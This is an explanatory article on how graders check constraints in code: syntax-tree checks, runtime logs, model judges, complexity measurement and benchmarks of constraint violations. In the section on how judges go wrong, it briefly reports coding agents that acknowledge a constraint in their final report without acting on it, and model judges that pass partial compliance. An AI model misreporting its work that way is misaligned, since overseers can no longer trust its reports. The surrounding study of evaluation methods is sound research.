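Here `exec` runs the answer's source code with the replacements in place. B now stops with an error. The version with `make` also stops with an error because `make` now refers to the blocked function, and `dict.fromkeys` does too because the replacement has no such method.

Sets and dictionaries written in braces still work, because Python builds them without looking up a name. `Counter` and `multimode` work too, since library code has its own names. The grader could replace `set` and `dict` throughout Python, but that would break much of the standard library, which depends on them.

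Blocking also makes it hard to judge functional correctness separately from constraint violations, because B would crash on every test and look functionally incorrect. Logging avoids this. The replacement can record the call and then build the set as usual, so the grader gets the test results and a record of the violation from the same run.

Logs are also useful for checking constraints on how the programmer works. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 358 tasks in existing software projects, with constraints such as which files to change and which tests to run. Some of its checks search the record of the agent's actions to see whether it ran a particular command, used a forbidden option or carried out steps in the required order. Others examine the code changes, for example to see whether the agent changed a file it should have left alone.

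A runtime check covers only what happens during the run. Suppose an answer sorts lists of up to 1,000 numbers and uses a set for longer ones. If no test list has more than 1,000 numbers, the log stays empty, although the syntax-tree check would find the call to `set`.

### Why every check makes mistakes

No tool can read any program and work out whether it will ever call `set` when it runs. If we take a program P that never calls `set` and add a call to `set` after its last line, the new program calls `set` only if P finishes, so we could use such a tool to find out whether P finishes. The restriction on P makes no real difference, because a programmer can replace any set with lists. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

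Whether a program ever reaches a forbidden call is therefore undecidable in general. Any check that always returns yes or no must be wrong about some programs, and its author can only choose whether it tends to flag too much or too little. Flagging every mention of `set` catches calls in code that can never run, while a runtime log misses any call that the logged runs didn't reach. The short syntax-tree check above makes both kinds of error.

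The limit doesn't apply to a rubric item about the source text alone. A teacher who bans the word `set` and braces outright can therefore enforce the ban exactly, but it also rules out some harmless code.

If a person reviews every flag, it is usually better to over-report, because students will complain about undeserved flags but not about undeserved passes. If nobody reviews the flags, as in a benchmark with thousands of answers, every false alarm affects the score.

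### Asking a model about each constraint

Some constraints can't be checked by searching for a construct. In ProjDevBench's bookstore project, the agent's program must not keep its main data permanently in memory or use the file system as a makeshift database. Programmers can break these rules in many ways, so Lu and colleagues have a model judge check them. They also have the judge enforce a limit of 65,536 lines in another project, which is odd because a script can count lines exactly.

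Studies differ in what they give the judge. In CIFE, Gunnu and colleagues give it the task, the code and the whole list of constraints, and tell it to consider each constraint independently and not to assume facts that aren't there. For each constraint, the judge writes a reason and then "true" or "false". Zhu and colleagues instead give their judge a single question, a written pass condition and an excerpt from the code changes or the record of the agent's actions. They use scripts to check pass conditions that reduce to a simple rule, and use the judge for more complex matters, such as whether the agent's final report is faithful to what it did.

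To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement can look impressive by luck, so they usually also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhu and colleagues had five senior engineers label 480 items and took the majority view. Their judge agreed with the majority on 89.4% of the items and had a kappa of 0.78, which implies chance agreement of about 52%.

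*Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow instructions from different sources, also compares one model judge with another. Its results are much worse than the others'.

| Source | Graders compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunnu and colleagues | Model judge and people | – | 0.83 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model judge and majority of five engineers | 89.4% | 0.78 |
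| Lu and colleagues, ProjDevBench | Model judge and majority of annotators, on explicit rules | 85.2% | 0.71 |
| *Harness-IF* | A related judge setup and people, 919 verdicts | 69.0% | 0.52 |
| *Harness-IF* | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges, sample of 200 verdicts | 62.1% | 0.16 |

Gunnu and colleagues' judge did about as well as a person could, since their two human annotators had a kappa of 0.84 with each other. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because kappa depends on the mix of verdicts and on how many options the graders have. The last row shows that leaderboard results can depend heavily on the judge. Changing it lowered one agent's pass rate by 40 percentage points and raised those of two others by 33. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare judges from different companies, so nobody knows how much their own ranking depends on the choice of judge.

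Part of the trouble may come from instructions that never applied. In a smaller comparison of 65 samples, *Harness-IF* found that verdicts depended on how judges decided whether an instruction applied. For example, if a task says to ask before deleting a file and the agent never needs to delete one, one judge might record a pass and another "not applicable". The rubric can specify beforehand how to grade such cases.

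### Checkers against a judge

For IFCodeBench, Huang and colleagues graded the answers of 19 models with both code-based checks and a model judge, and they report that the results "align closely". They compare totals, such as the share of problems on which a model followed every instruction, separately for problems with one to three, four to six, and seven or more instructions. Across the 57 pairs of totals, the average gap between the checks and the judge is 2.7 percentage points.

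The largest gap between the checkers' and the judge's results is 15.2 points, for the model Seed-OSS-36B on problems with seven or more instructions. It followed all the instructions 64.0% of the time according to the checkers and 79.2% according to the judge. It ranks ninth among the 19 models on the checkers' results and second on the judge's.

Two graders can also reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual answers. If each fails 20 answers out of 100, they might agree about all 100 or disagree about as many as 40. Huang and colleagues report no agreement figure for individual answers, so their result shows that the two methods usually give a model similar scores, but not that they find the same violations.

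The match between the checkers and the judge also doesn't show which is right when they differ. The paper treats the match as evidence that the checkers are reliable, which assumes that the judge is reliable too. If the instruction is to include exactly one `if` statement and the code contains an `if`/`elif`/`else` chain, a judge that reads the code the way a person does might well be right and the checker wrong.

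### How judges go wrong

Models seem to err mostly by being lenient when they judge constraints. In 41.2% of the disagreements that Zhu and colleagues found, the evidence showed that the agent had done only part of what the constraint required, and the judge tended to pass it anyway. One constraint asked the agent to report the changed files, the commands it ran and the test results, and the judge could pass an agent that reported only some of these. Splitting such a constraint into three rubric items should help.

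In another 26.7%, the agent did the right things in the wrong order, such as changing the code before reproducing the bug. In 19.4%, it acknowledged the constraint in its final report but didn't act on it. Kappa was 0.86 on items that a simple rule could settle and 0.69 on items about the order of steps or about which of two constraints takes priority.

Models can be far too strict when judging whether code is correct. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) showed five models a correct program and a buggy one for each of over 700 programming tasks, without letting them run the code. When asked only for a yes or no answer, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs from HumanEval and accepted 2.4% of the buggy ones. It rejected 58.5% of the correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 73.2% when the prompt asked for both an explanation and a corrected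 version of any faulty program. It accepted no buggy programs under either of the longer prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, from 26.2% to 34.1% and then 36.0%. In all these prompts the verdict came before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have caused the extra rejections. Merely asking for faults appears to have made the models more likely to find them. A grader who wants reasons should ask for them before the verdict, as Gunnu and colleagues do, and should ask for them whether the code passes or fails.

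The models also rejected code for breaking requirements that the task never stated. This was the main reason for 14.1% of the 4,190 wrongful rejections that Jin and Chen classified. A judge that makes this mistake might reject answer A for copying the list, although the duplicate task sets no limit on memory.

Judges can also overlook requirements that the task does state. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), 37% of the wrongful acceptances came from bugs that the judge missed. In one example, the code lacked a null check that the description had explicitly asked for.

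The tasks in these last two studies mostly concern what the code does, so their error rates don't directly apply to bans on constructs. Spotting a call to `set` is easier than predicting a program's output, and today's leading models are well ahead of GPT-4o. The wording of the question may explain why the errors go in opposite directions. Jin and Chen asked an open question about whether the code met the requirement, which invites a search for faults. Zhu and colleagues supplied a specific pass condition, and their judge often accepted evidence for only part of it.

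### Choosing a method

A sensible rule is to use the simplest check that can express the constraint, and to keep the model judge for what remains.

| Constraint | Method to try first | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Banned libraries | List of permitted imports | Missing a library that a permitted one loads |
| Banned text with one usual spelling | Text search that skips comments | Flagging the same text inside a name or a string |
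| Banned or required construct | Syntax-tree check | Missing aliases, flagging unused code |
| Line length, nesting or layout | Linter | Using a threshold that differs from the task's |
| Commands, files changed or order of steps | Record of the work | Missing anything the record leaves out |
| Clear comments, good names or design rules | Model judge with a written pass condition | Accepting partial compliance |

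Combining methods helps when they fail for different reasons. A model judge would probably detect that `make` is just another name for `set`, while a syntax-tree check won't miss a call to `set` in the middle of a long file. To check for banned constructs, a grader can run both and have a person review the answers where the results differ.

A person should also check the flagged line before it lowers someone's grade, because a false alarm would lower the grade unfairly and checking one line takes a minute. If the rubric doesn't cover the case, more checks won't settle it, so someone has to make a ruling and apply it to every answer.

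Violations that every method missed produce no disagreements or flags, so a person has to look for them by reading a random sample of the answers that passed. If a sample of 100 contains no violations, the grader can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all passing answers are wrong.

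## Checking limits on running time and memory

The last item in the duplicate task's rubric is whether the code runs in O(n log n) time. Running the code can't settle this, because the limit describes how the work grows as lists get arbitrarily long, and a test covers only lists of a few lengths. Suppose someone adds two lines to answer A that make it compare every pair of numbers in any list of more than a billion. The program now takes quadratic time but still passes every test anyone is likely to run.

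A person reading that code would spot the problem at once, but no tool can catch every case like it, for the same reason that no tool can always determine whether a program will call `set`. Suppose someone extends answer A so that it first runs a program P, which needs no input, for n steps, where n is the length of the list, and then compares every pair of numbers only if P has finished. The extended answer breaks the limit exactly when P eventually finishes, so a tool that could always determine whether code breaks the limit would solve the halting problem.

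Most code that people write for such tasks is far easier to judge. A grader can estimate how its running time or memory use grows with input size from measurements, or work it out from the source. The task's author can also replace the limit with one that a test can check, such as five seconds on a list of at most 200,000 numbers.

### Time limits in programming contests

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how programming contests usually enforce limits on time and memory. An automatic judge compiles the program, runs it on hidden tests under fixed limits, and returns one of six verdicts: accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, runtime error or compile error.

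With a five-second limit and a list of 200,000 different numbers, such a judge would separate A from C. At 50 million comparisons a second, C needs 400 seconds, while A needs well under one. C would get "time limit exceeded", and D would get "wrong answer" if the tests included a case where it fails.

Both verdicts count as failures, so a contest treats meeting the time limit as part of correctness. The label only partly distinguishes slow programs from wrong ones. Deng and colleagues point out that it depends on the first test the program fails, so a program that is both slow and wrong is labeled for whichever fault appears first. Benchmarks built on contest problems usually drop the label and report a pass rate.

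This affects how to read those pass rates. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared rejected programs by people with those by three language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 14.9% of the human failures and 30.0% of the models' failures. Nearly a third of the models' programs that counted as incorrect may therefore have been like C, too slow but otherwise correct.

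### Inputs that expose slow code

A time limit catches slow code only if at least one test makes the code slow. The simplest mistake is to use short inputs. One of He and colleagues' example tasks is to add up the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A small model wrote a double loop, which takes quadratic time. The code passed the tests in TACO, an older dataset of contest problems, because their lists were short, but any long random list would have made it exceed the time limit.

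Long random inputs aren't always enough. Another problem, ABC139C from the contest site AtCoder, gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row. A player can start on any square and move right as long as the next square is no higher, and the program must find the most moves possible. One pass over the row solves this, but a model's answer simulated the walk from every starting square.

On random heights, these walks average only about 0.7 moves, because the chance of making at least k moves is 1/(k + 1)!. The program therefore makes only about 170,000 comparisons in total. If the heights decrease throughout, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program makes about 5 billion comparisons. The answer passed the large random tests but timed out on a decreasing sequence.

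The duplicate task can mislead a grader in the same way. On 200,000 random numbers between 1 and 1,000, C usually finds a repeat of the first number after about a thousand comparisons and stops. To catch C, a grader needs a long list with no repeats.

He and colleagues generate such inputs systematically. They ask a model to describe several flawed solutions to a problem, work out when each would fail or run too long, and write a program that produces inputs to trigger those failures. Correct programs written by people supply the expected outputs. Adding these targeted inputs to the ordinary ones raised precision, the share of accepted programs that should have been accepted, from 64.7% to 79.2% for code from a small model, but only from 91.2% to 93.2% for code from GPT-4o. Weaker models probably write more of the naive solutions that these inputs target.

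In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also have a model write inputs designed to cause time-outs, along with exhaustive small cases and large random or extreme ones. They compared several test suites on 195,988 human contest submissions, half of which were correct.

| Test suite | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
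| HardTests (He and colleagues' dataset) | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

These rates cover every kind of fault, so they don't show how much slow code each suite lets through. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues removed the time-out inputs from their own suite. On 720 recent problems, the share of faulty programs accepted rose from 1.3% to 1.4%, well within the margin of error. The large random and extreme inputs presumably already caught most of the slow programs. Purpose-built inputs matter a great deal for a problem like ABC139C, but such problems may be fairly rare.

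Even official tests miss some cases. Deng and colleagues trained a model called ARBITER to read a program, run experiments on it and, if it finds a likely fault, write an input that makes the program fail. One program it examined had scored 100 out of 100 in the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). The program solved the main problem efficiently, but then grouped cows with identical strategies and ran a pointless loop of c² steps for each group of c cows.

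ARBITER first compared the program with a brute-force solution on 2,000 small random cases and found no wrong answers. To test running time, it then picked out the loop and built an input in which all 200,000 cows had the same strategy. The program needed 4 × 10¹⁰ loop steps on this input and exceeded the time limit. The correct output was 0 because every game between the cows ended in a tie.

Across two benchmarks, ARBITER broke 62.7% of the faulty programs, compared with 40.6% for the same model before training. GPT-5.5, a larger model working without tools, broke 81.5%. ARBITER also broke 50.7% of a group of programs that had passed another site's standard tests but that a user later broke with a new input. In 11.8% to 29.9% of ARBITER's successes, depending on the set of problems, the program failed by exceeding the time limit. The paper doesn't report what share of slow programs ARBITER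 caught.

A grader should also check that a hostile input is fair. Zhou and colleagues' extreme inputs include some that cause hash collisions. These would slow down answer B, but the duplicate task's rubric is based on expected time for hash tables, so a grader using it should leave those inputs out.

### Measuring growth

A grader can double the length of the list and measure how much the work increases, instead of checking whether the program finishes within a time limit. When the list grows from 100,000 to 200,000 items, the common growth rates give these ratios.

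| Growth | Work at 200,000 divided by work at 100,000 |
|---|---|
| n | 2.00 |
| n log n | 2.12 |
| n log² n | 2.25 |
| n² | 4.00 |

The ratio should be near 2.1 for A and near 4 for C, so even rough timings separate them. The speeds of the computer and the programming language cancel out of the ratio. The list must contain no repeats, or C may stop early. It should also be in random order, because Python's sort takes only linear time on a list that is already sorted.

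Counting operations is more precise than timing them. A grader can wrap each number in an object that records every comparison, so much shorter lists are enough. On lists of 1,000 and 2,000 distinct numbers, C makes 499,500 and 1,999,000 comparisons, a ratio of 4.002. A's ratio at those lengths is about 2.2. Timing such short runs would be much less informative, because Python's fixed startup time could far exceed the difference between them.

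Doubling is poor at detecting an extra logarithm. The ratios for n and n log n differ by only 6%, which is easily lost in the noise of ordinary timings. Published tools make allowances for this. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *AlgoBench*, run each program at four input sizes and fit the formula

T(n) = c · n^α · (log n)^γ

to the running times. They mark a program as too slow if the fitted α exceeds the target by more than 0.15. Since the formula has a separate exponent for the logarithm, a program that takes n log² n time could pass this check under an n log n limit. The duplicate task's rubric already treats that excess as a minor breach, so the loss is small there.

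Song and colleagues time the program, inspect its syntax tree for nested loops, recursion and large allocations, and look for structural signs of the expected algorithm. A program gets credit for meeting the time target only if it passes the tests and all three checks. If the evidence is incomplete, they label the result "uncertain", which is a good idea for any grader. The algorithm check is more questionable, because a programmer could meet the same time limit with a method that the problem's author never thought of.

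### Sorting programs into complexity classes

A grader can also fit several curves to the measurements and choose the best. Mehta and Aryan (2024), in *CASET*, propose this for introductory courses, where teachers may want to know whether a student used binary search. Their tool runs each submission on inputs of different lengths, records a detailed trace of each run, and plots the traces against input length. It then fits a curve for each growth rate the teacher considers possible and assigns the program to the class whose curve has the smallest mean squared error. A submission that passes every test but falls in the wrong class counts as wrong.

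Their results show how risky that last step is. For recursive merge sort, which takes n log n time, the n log n curve's error was about 43 times smaller than the quadratic curve's. But for iterative merge sort, which also takes n log n time, the two errors were close, at 5.33 × 10⁸ and 5.85 × 10⁸. With slightly different measurements, a correct program could have been classified as quadratic and failed.

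The inputs were too short for a reliable answer. All had fewer than 100 items, and at that length the linear term contributed most of the value of even the quadratic curve for iterative merge sort. Longer inputs would have helped, but tracing bubble sort on 100 of these short ones already took two hours. Mehta and Aryan accept that their tracing software is too slow for a real course. Counting comparisons, as described above, would be much faster.

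Chambon and colleagues built a more robust version for Python. It enlarges one example input in several ways and measures the program's running time and memory use on each enlarged input. It then fits a curve for each of the main complexity classes, with a preference for simpler ones, and combines the results from the different ways of enlarging the input. The outcome is, in their words, "an empirical estimate" rather than a proof.

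On samples of 125 programs each, the estimates matched a human reviewer's labels for 84% of programs on running time and 82% on memory. When the researchers repeated the measurements on the same code, the running-time label stayed the same in 91.9% of cases and the memory label in 89.1%. Getting about one label in six wrong is tolerable when averaging over hundreds of programs, but not when deciding one student's mark. The tool may also enlarge inputs beyond what the task allows, so it could report a growth rate that the program would never show on permitted inputs.

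### Comparison with a reference solution

Teachers usually have a model solution to measure submissions against. In *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, Challen and Nordick (2025) describe QUESTIONER, which generates tests for Java and Kotlin exercises from the teacher's solution. They have used it since 2020 to write nearly 800 problems for a large introductory course.

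QUESTIONER counts the lines that a student's program executes and compares the total with the teacher's. Unlike running time, this count is the same on every machine. Challen and Nordick suggest that executing 50% more lines than the reference may be fine, while executing four times as many may be worth fixing. The teacher decides whether a large difference lowers the grade or only triggers a hint, and can set tighter bounds for exercises about performance.

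Counting executed lines also works on the duplicate task if answer A is the reference. On a list of ten different numbers, A executes 21 lines and C executes 112, about five times as many. With 1,000 numbers, C executes about 500 times as many lines as A. A single ratio depends on constant factors as well as growth, so a teacher checking an O-notation limit should see whether the ratio rises as the lists get longer.

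Line counts are misleading when one line does a lot of work. A's call to `sorted` counts as one line whether the list has ten numbers or ten million. B has only one line in its body, so if B were the reference, A would appear about 2,000 times slower on a list of 1,000 numbers. Challen and Nordick acknowledge that the count doesn't translate directly into the work a program does. Line counts are more reliable in an introductory course, where students write most of the loops themselves, than in code that relies on a library.

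### Working out the growth from the code

The duplicate task's rubric prioritizes analyzing the algorithm, so a person or a program has to read the code. This is easy for C, which has one loop over the list inside another, but counting loops is not enough.

```python
def has_duplicate(nums):
    seen = []
    for x in nums:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.append(x)
    return False
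```

This answer uses no set or dictionary and has only one visible loop, but `x in seen` searches a list from the beginning each time, so the program makes as many comparisons as C when there are no repeats. A tool that counts nested loops would pass it unless the tool also accounted for the running time of each built-in operation. The tool could also wrongly fail a program whose inner loop continues from where it last stopped, since that loop makes only one pass over the list in total.

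Language models can identify the time complexity of most built-in operations, and some developers now use them to judge the complexity of whole programs. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes training a small general model with a separate judge model that estimates each program's time complexity and compares it with a reference optimum. The model being trained receives the efficiency reward only if its program passes every test.

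The accuracy of such judges depends heavily on whether they are assessing time or memory. Chambon and colleagues asked 14 models to name the complexity of existing programs. For time, the best model got 64.2% right, compared with 39.5% for a baseline that always answers O(n). For memory, the best score was 47.7%, hardly better than the baseline's 45.4%. All 14 models are well behind today's leading ones, and the answer key came from the measuring tool, which also makes mistakes. Even so, a teacher should test a model judge on programs of known complexity before relying on it to check a memory limit.

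Analysis and measurement work best together, as one of ARBITER's correct acceptances illustrates. The program being graded tracked sums over square windows in a grid. ARBITER worked out that each change to the grid affected at most 625 windows, which made 18.75 million steps for the largest permitted input. It then ran the program on an input of that size, which took 0.088 seconds. The analysis identified the worst case and the timing showed that the program handled it fast enough, but neither would have been convincing alone.

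### Models asked for a stated complexity

Chambon and colleagues also asked models to write programs with a given complexity. An answer succeeded if it passed the tests and the measuring tool placed it in the requested complexity class. The best model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra, succeeded on 33.5% of running-time tasks, although it solved 80.0% of the problems when the prompt didn't mention complexity. A weaker model that was never told the requirement reached 12.1% by chance.

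A second measure, All@1, gives credit for a problem only if the model produces a working program for every complexity class the problem allows. Qwen3 32B had the best score for time, at 6.5%. Many of the failures came from requests for slower programs. The models tended to return their fastest solution, even though they could have added an unnecessary sort to slow it down.

These figures look worse than they would under an ordinary time limit. A linear program is also O(n²) in the standard sense, so it complies with a task that says "at most O(n²)", but the benchmark fails it if the requested class was n². The success rate on each problem's fastest class is the closest figure to normal compliance, because programs are rarely too fast for that class. Nemotron-Ultra reached 51.8% on that measure, still well below 80.0%, so a substantial part of the difficulty is real, although errors in the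 measuring tool also lower the score.

Song and colleagues' later benchmark tests whether models can adapt when a familiar problem changes. They modify contest problems so that the original solution no longer works, for example by raising the maximum input length from 2,000 to 200,000, and set time and memory targets for each new version. For every model given a plain prompt, the share of problems with at least one passing answer out of five was higher than the share of answers that also met the time target. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4, at 26.7 percentage points, and narrowest for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 9.1 points each.

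That gap overstates how much working code was too slow. The first figure is based on five attempts per problem and the second isn't, so the two would differ even if every working answer met the target. Some of the tests were also weak. On one packing problem, every sampled answer passed with a shortcut that gives wrong results on some inputs. The benchmark shows that tests alone miss unsuitable algorithms in code from fairly recent models, but it doesn't isolate the rate of time-limit violations.

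### Memory limits

Most of these methods also work for memory. Contest judges stop a program that uses more than a fixed amount of memory, and a grader can double the list and compare the memory used. For the duplicate task, C's extra memory stays the same however long the list is, while A's doubles when the list does, because `sorted` makes a second list.

The grader first has to decide which memory counts. The input takes up space proportional to n, so a limit of O(1) makes sense only for memory beyond the input. Chambon and colleagues found that reasoning models often misunderstood this even when the prompt explained it.

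If a limit exists because memory is scarce, the grader should measure a program's peak memory use rather than the total it allocates. QUESTIONER adds up all the memory a program allocates, which is a reasonable way to spot wasteful code. But a program that creates and discards a small list a million times has a huge total and a tiny peak, and it would run well on a small device.

O-notation hides differences that can decide whether a program fits within a memory limit. A and B both comply with "O(n) extra memory" because the extra memory each needs is proportional to n. But for a million different numbers in ordinary 64-bit Python, A's second list takes about 8 megabytes and B's set takes roughly 30, so only A would meet a limit of 20 megabytes of extra memory.

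### When good code misses the clock

The same problem affects time limits and leads to two opposite errors. Suppose a program in a compiled language such as C++ makes a billion comparisons a second. Under a two-second limit, a C++ version of answer C could handle about 63,000 different numbers, while the Python version would fail at around 14,000. On a test with 50,000 numbers, the judge would reject answer C in Python and accept the same algorithm in C++.

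Code that meets the stated bound can also fail. Answer A in Python runs in O(n log n) time but could easily take longer than two seconds on ten million numbers. A slower computer or a busy server could cause the same failure with fewer numbers. Some contest sites give slower languages more time for this reason. Deng and colleagues ran each accepted program several times in case its verdict changed.

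Nobody seems to have measured how often compliant code fails only because it exceeds the time limit. Zhou and colleagues' table shows test suites rejecting between 14% and 46% of correct programs, but they say that such rejections often come from invalid inputs. For example, if a task allows at most 200,000 numbers and a test contains ten million, a good program may time out on an input it was never supposed to handle.

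Graders can avoid most of these errors by using a list long enough that running time depends far more on the algorithm than on the computer or language. With 200,000 different numbers, algorithm A takes a fraction of a second in Python and algorithm C takes several minutes, so almost any limit between two seconds and a minute gives the right verdict. The list should be longer for C++, because algorithm C would finish this one in about 20 seconds.

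No convenient input length lets a time limit separate O(n) solutions from O(n log n) ones. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, and the difference in speed between two programming languages can be larger than that. A teacher who wants to enforce linear time has to read the code or count operations.

An answer that times out should still pass an "O(n log n)" rubric item if its work grows about 2.1-fold when the list doubles and the code shows no sign of a slower case. If the author needed a result within two seconds, they should have stated that limit in the task, along with the language, the machine and the longest input.

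## How often models' working code breaks constraints

Answer B passes every test but breaks the ban on sets. To show how often models write code like this, a benchmark would have to report the share of passing answers that break at least one constraint. Most benchmarks instead report the share of all answers that pass the tests and the share of all answers that comply with the constraints. These two figures give upper and lower bounds on the missing share.

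Suppose 80 of 100 answers pass the tests and 50 satisfy every constraint. If all 50 compliant answers pass, the other 30 passing answers break a constraint, which is 37.5% of the 80. If the 20 answers that fail the tests all comply, only 30 of the passing answers do, and the other 50 are 62.5% of the 80. For a pass rate p and a compliance rate q, the general rule is

(p − q) / p ≤ share of passing answers that break a constraint ≤ (1 − q) / p

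where a lower limit below 0 counts as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1.

The compliance rate here must be strict compliance, the share of answers that satisfy every constraint of their task. Papers often also report partial compliance, the average fraction of a task's constraints that an answer satisfies, which can be much higher.

### Five instructions at once

The most detailed figures come from SWE-IF, originally called Vibe Checker, which Zhong and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a Python linter, and ended up with 30 instructions: nine on style, nine on code logic, six on documentation, four on error handling and two on libraries. Ruff checks 27 of them.

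The results exclude any instruction that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without losing correctness, so they show how models cope with fairly demanding instructions. A typical user's instructions may be easier.

Zhong and colleagues used 1,140 practical programming problems from the benchmark BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, a model chose five instructions that were relevant and didn't contradict each other. Two of the authors checked 500 of its choices and found no bad ones. The team then tested 31 models, the newest from mid-2025. The LiveCodeBench results cover only 24 of them, because the other seven failed too often to return a complete answer.

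With all five instructions in one prompt, the best strict compliance was 46.75% on BigCodeBench tasks (Claude 4 Opus) and 40.95% on LiveCodeBench tasks (GPT-5). The last column of the table shows the results when the instructions arrived one at a time.

| Model | Tasks | One instruction | Three | Five | Five, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | BigCodeBench | 88.8% | 64.2% | 46.8% | 42.1% |
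| GPT-5 | BigCodeBench | 82.9% | 54.0% | 34.4% | 48.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | LiveCodeBench | 78.9% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 82.2% | 55.2% | 41.0% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LiveCodeBench | 75.8% | 45.5% | 29.6% | 32.8% |

The instructions don't change what the code should output, but adding five of them lowered pass@1 by an average of just under 6% on BigCodeBench tasks and 6.6% on LiveCodeBench tasks. These are relative falls, so a model that passed 50% of the tasks would drop to about 47%. In five runs on four Gemini models, pass@1 had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the average fall.

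Zhong and colleagues write that pass@1 fell for every model, but their full tables contain exceptions. With five instructions in one prompt, Claude 4 Opus passed slightly more BigCodeBench tasks than with none, and GPT-4o mini's pass@1 rose from 22.3% to about 25.1% on LiveCodeBench. The tests may also cause a small part of the fall. One instruction asks models to replace Python's `open` function with a newer way of reading files, but some tests supply a fake `open`, so code that follows the instruction can fail them.

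### The share of passing answers that break a constraint

Zhong and colleagues don't report the share of passing answers that broke an instruction, but they give the pass rate and the instruction-following rate for the same answers. With five instructions in one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages on the LiveCodeBench tasks correspond to 878 answers that passed the tests and 312 that followed every instruction. At least 566 of the passing answers must have broken an instruction, and at most 743 could have, because only 743 of all the answers broke one. The share is therefore between 64% and 85%.

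The same calculation gives much wider ranges for some other results.

| Model and tasks | Passed the tests | Followed every instruction | Passing answers that broke one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LiveCodeBench, one instruction | 85.4% | 75.8% | 11% to 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LiveCodeBench, five instructions | 83.2% | 29.6% | 64% to 85% |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench, five instructions | 66.6% | 41.0% | 39% to 89% |
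| Claude 4 Opus, BigCodeBench, five instructions | 52.1% | 46.8% | 10% to 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, IFEvalCode, English | 38.5% | 22.6% | 41% to 100% |

The last row comes from *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in eight programming languages. Computer science graduates wrote its 810 problems in English and translated them into Chinese. Each problem has one function that tests the code's outputs and another that checks whether the code follows the instructions, such as those on naming, the number of lines and the choice of algorithm. The annotators left out problems that half of a group of models could already solve, which helps explain why both rates are so low.

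The results vary widely between programming languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 37.3% of the Java problems but followed the instructions on only 7.8%, so at least 79% of its passing Java answers broke an instruction. In Shell it followed the instructions more often than it passed the tests (43% against 36%), so the formula gives no useful lower limit on the share of passing answers that broke an instruction. Yang and colleagues show the overlap between passing the tests and following the instructions only in Venn diagrams, one per programming language, and give no rates for individual models. Their English table also gives o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini identical scores throughout, which looks like a copying error.

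The researchers also generated new problems with both kinds of check and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the examples that passed both. Its pass rate on the English problems rose from 29.9% to 40.3%, and its compliance rate rose from 20.7% to 34.2%. The larger gain in compliance suggests that many violations come from what developers train models to do, and that training can reduce these violations without making the code less correct.

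Also reporting the share of working code that breaks constraints would take little extra work, since these benchmarks already record whether each answer works and whether it follows the constraints. Huang and colleagues likewise list functional and instruction scores separately for IFCodeBench.

### Which constraints fail most

In SWE-IF, five of the seven leading models followed instructions about documentation least often, on both sets of tasks. When given five instructions in one prompt on BigCodeBench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 52% of those about documentation, 84% of those about logic and 90% of those about style. The other two models, o4 mini and Kimi K2, had more trouble with style or logic.

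Instructions about error handling and libraries had success rates near 100%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models reliably follow constraints that have an obvious, local form in the code. Some of these checks are also easy to pass by accident. One instruction is to use the exception name `OSError` instead of its older aliases, but the check only searches for the aliases, so an answer that never mentions such an exception passes.

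Requirements about data structures seem harder for models to meet. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces MultiCodeIF, which has 2,021 tasks and 27 types of constraint. The paper reports results for six models, run in spring 2025 on the 1,526 tasks that have a single constraint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, satisfying 63.0%. Averaged over the six models, compliance was about 74% for constraints on the language, libraries and syntax, about 50% for data structures, and about a third for code quality, which a model judge assessed. MultiCodeIF has no functional tests, so it can't show how many of the violations were in working code.

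For *CODEALIGNBENCH*, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) showed 30 programmers pairs of solutions that both passed the tests. The programmers picked the solution they preferred from each pair and wrote an instruction that would turn the other into something like it. This produced 228 usable instructions, such as "avoid using recursion" and "use symbolic constants".

The benchmark assigns an instruction only where it applies to code that a model has already written. For example, it assigns "avoid using recursion" only when that code is recursive. This makes it harder to comply by accident. When GPT-5 received each instruction together with a Python problem, it followed 90% of the instructions about structure, 77% of those about algorithms, performance or correctness, and 55% of those about appearance.

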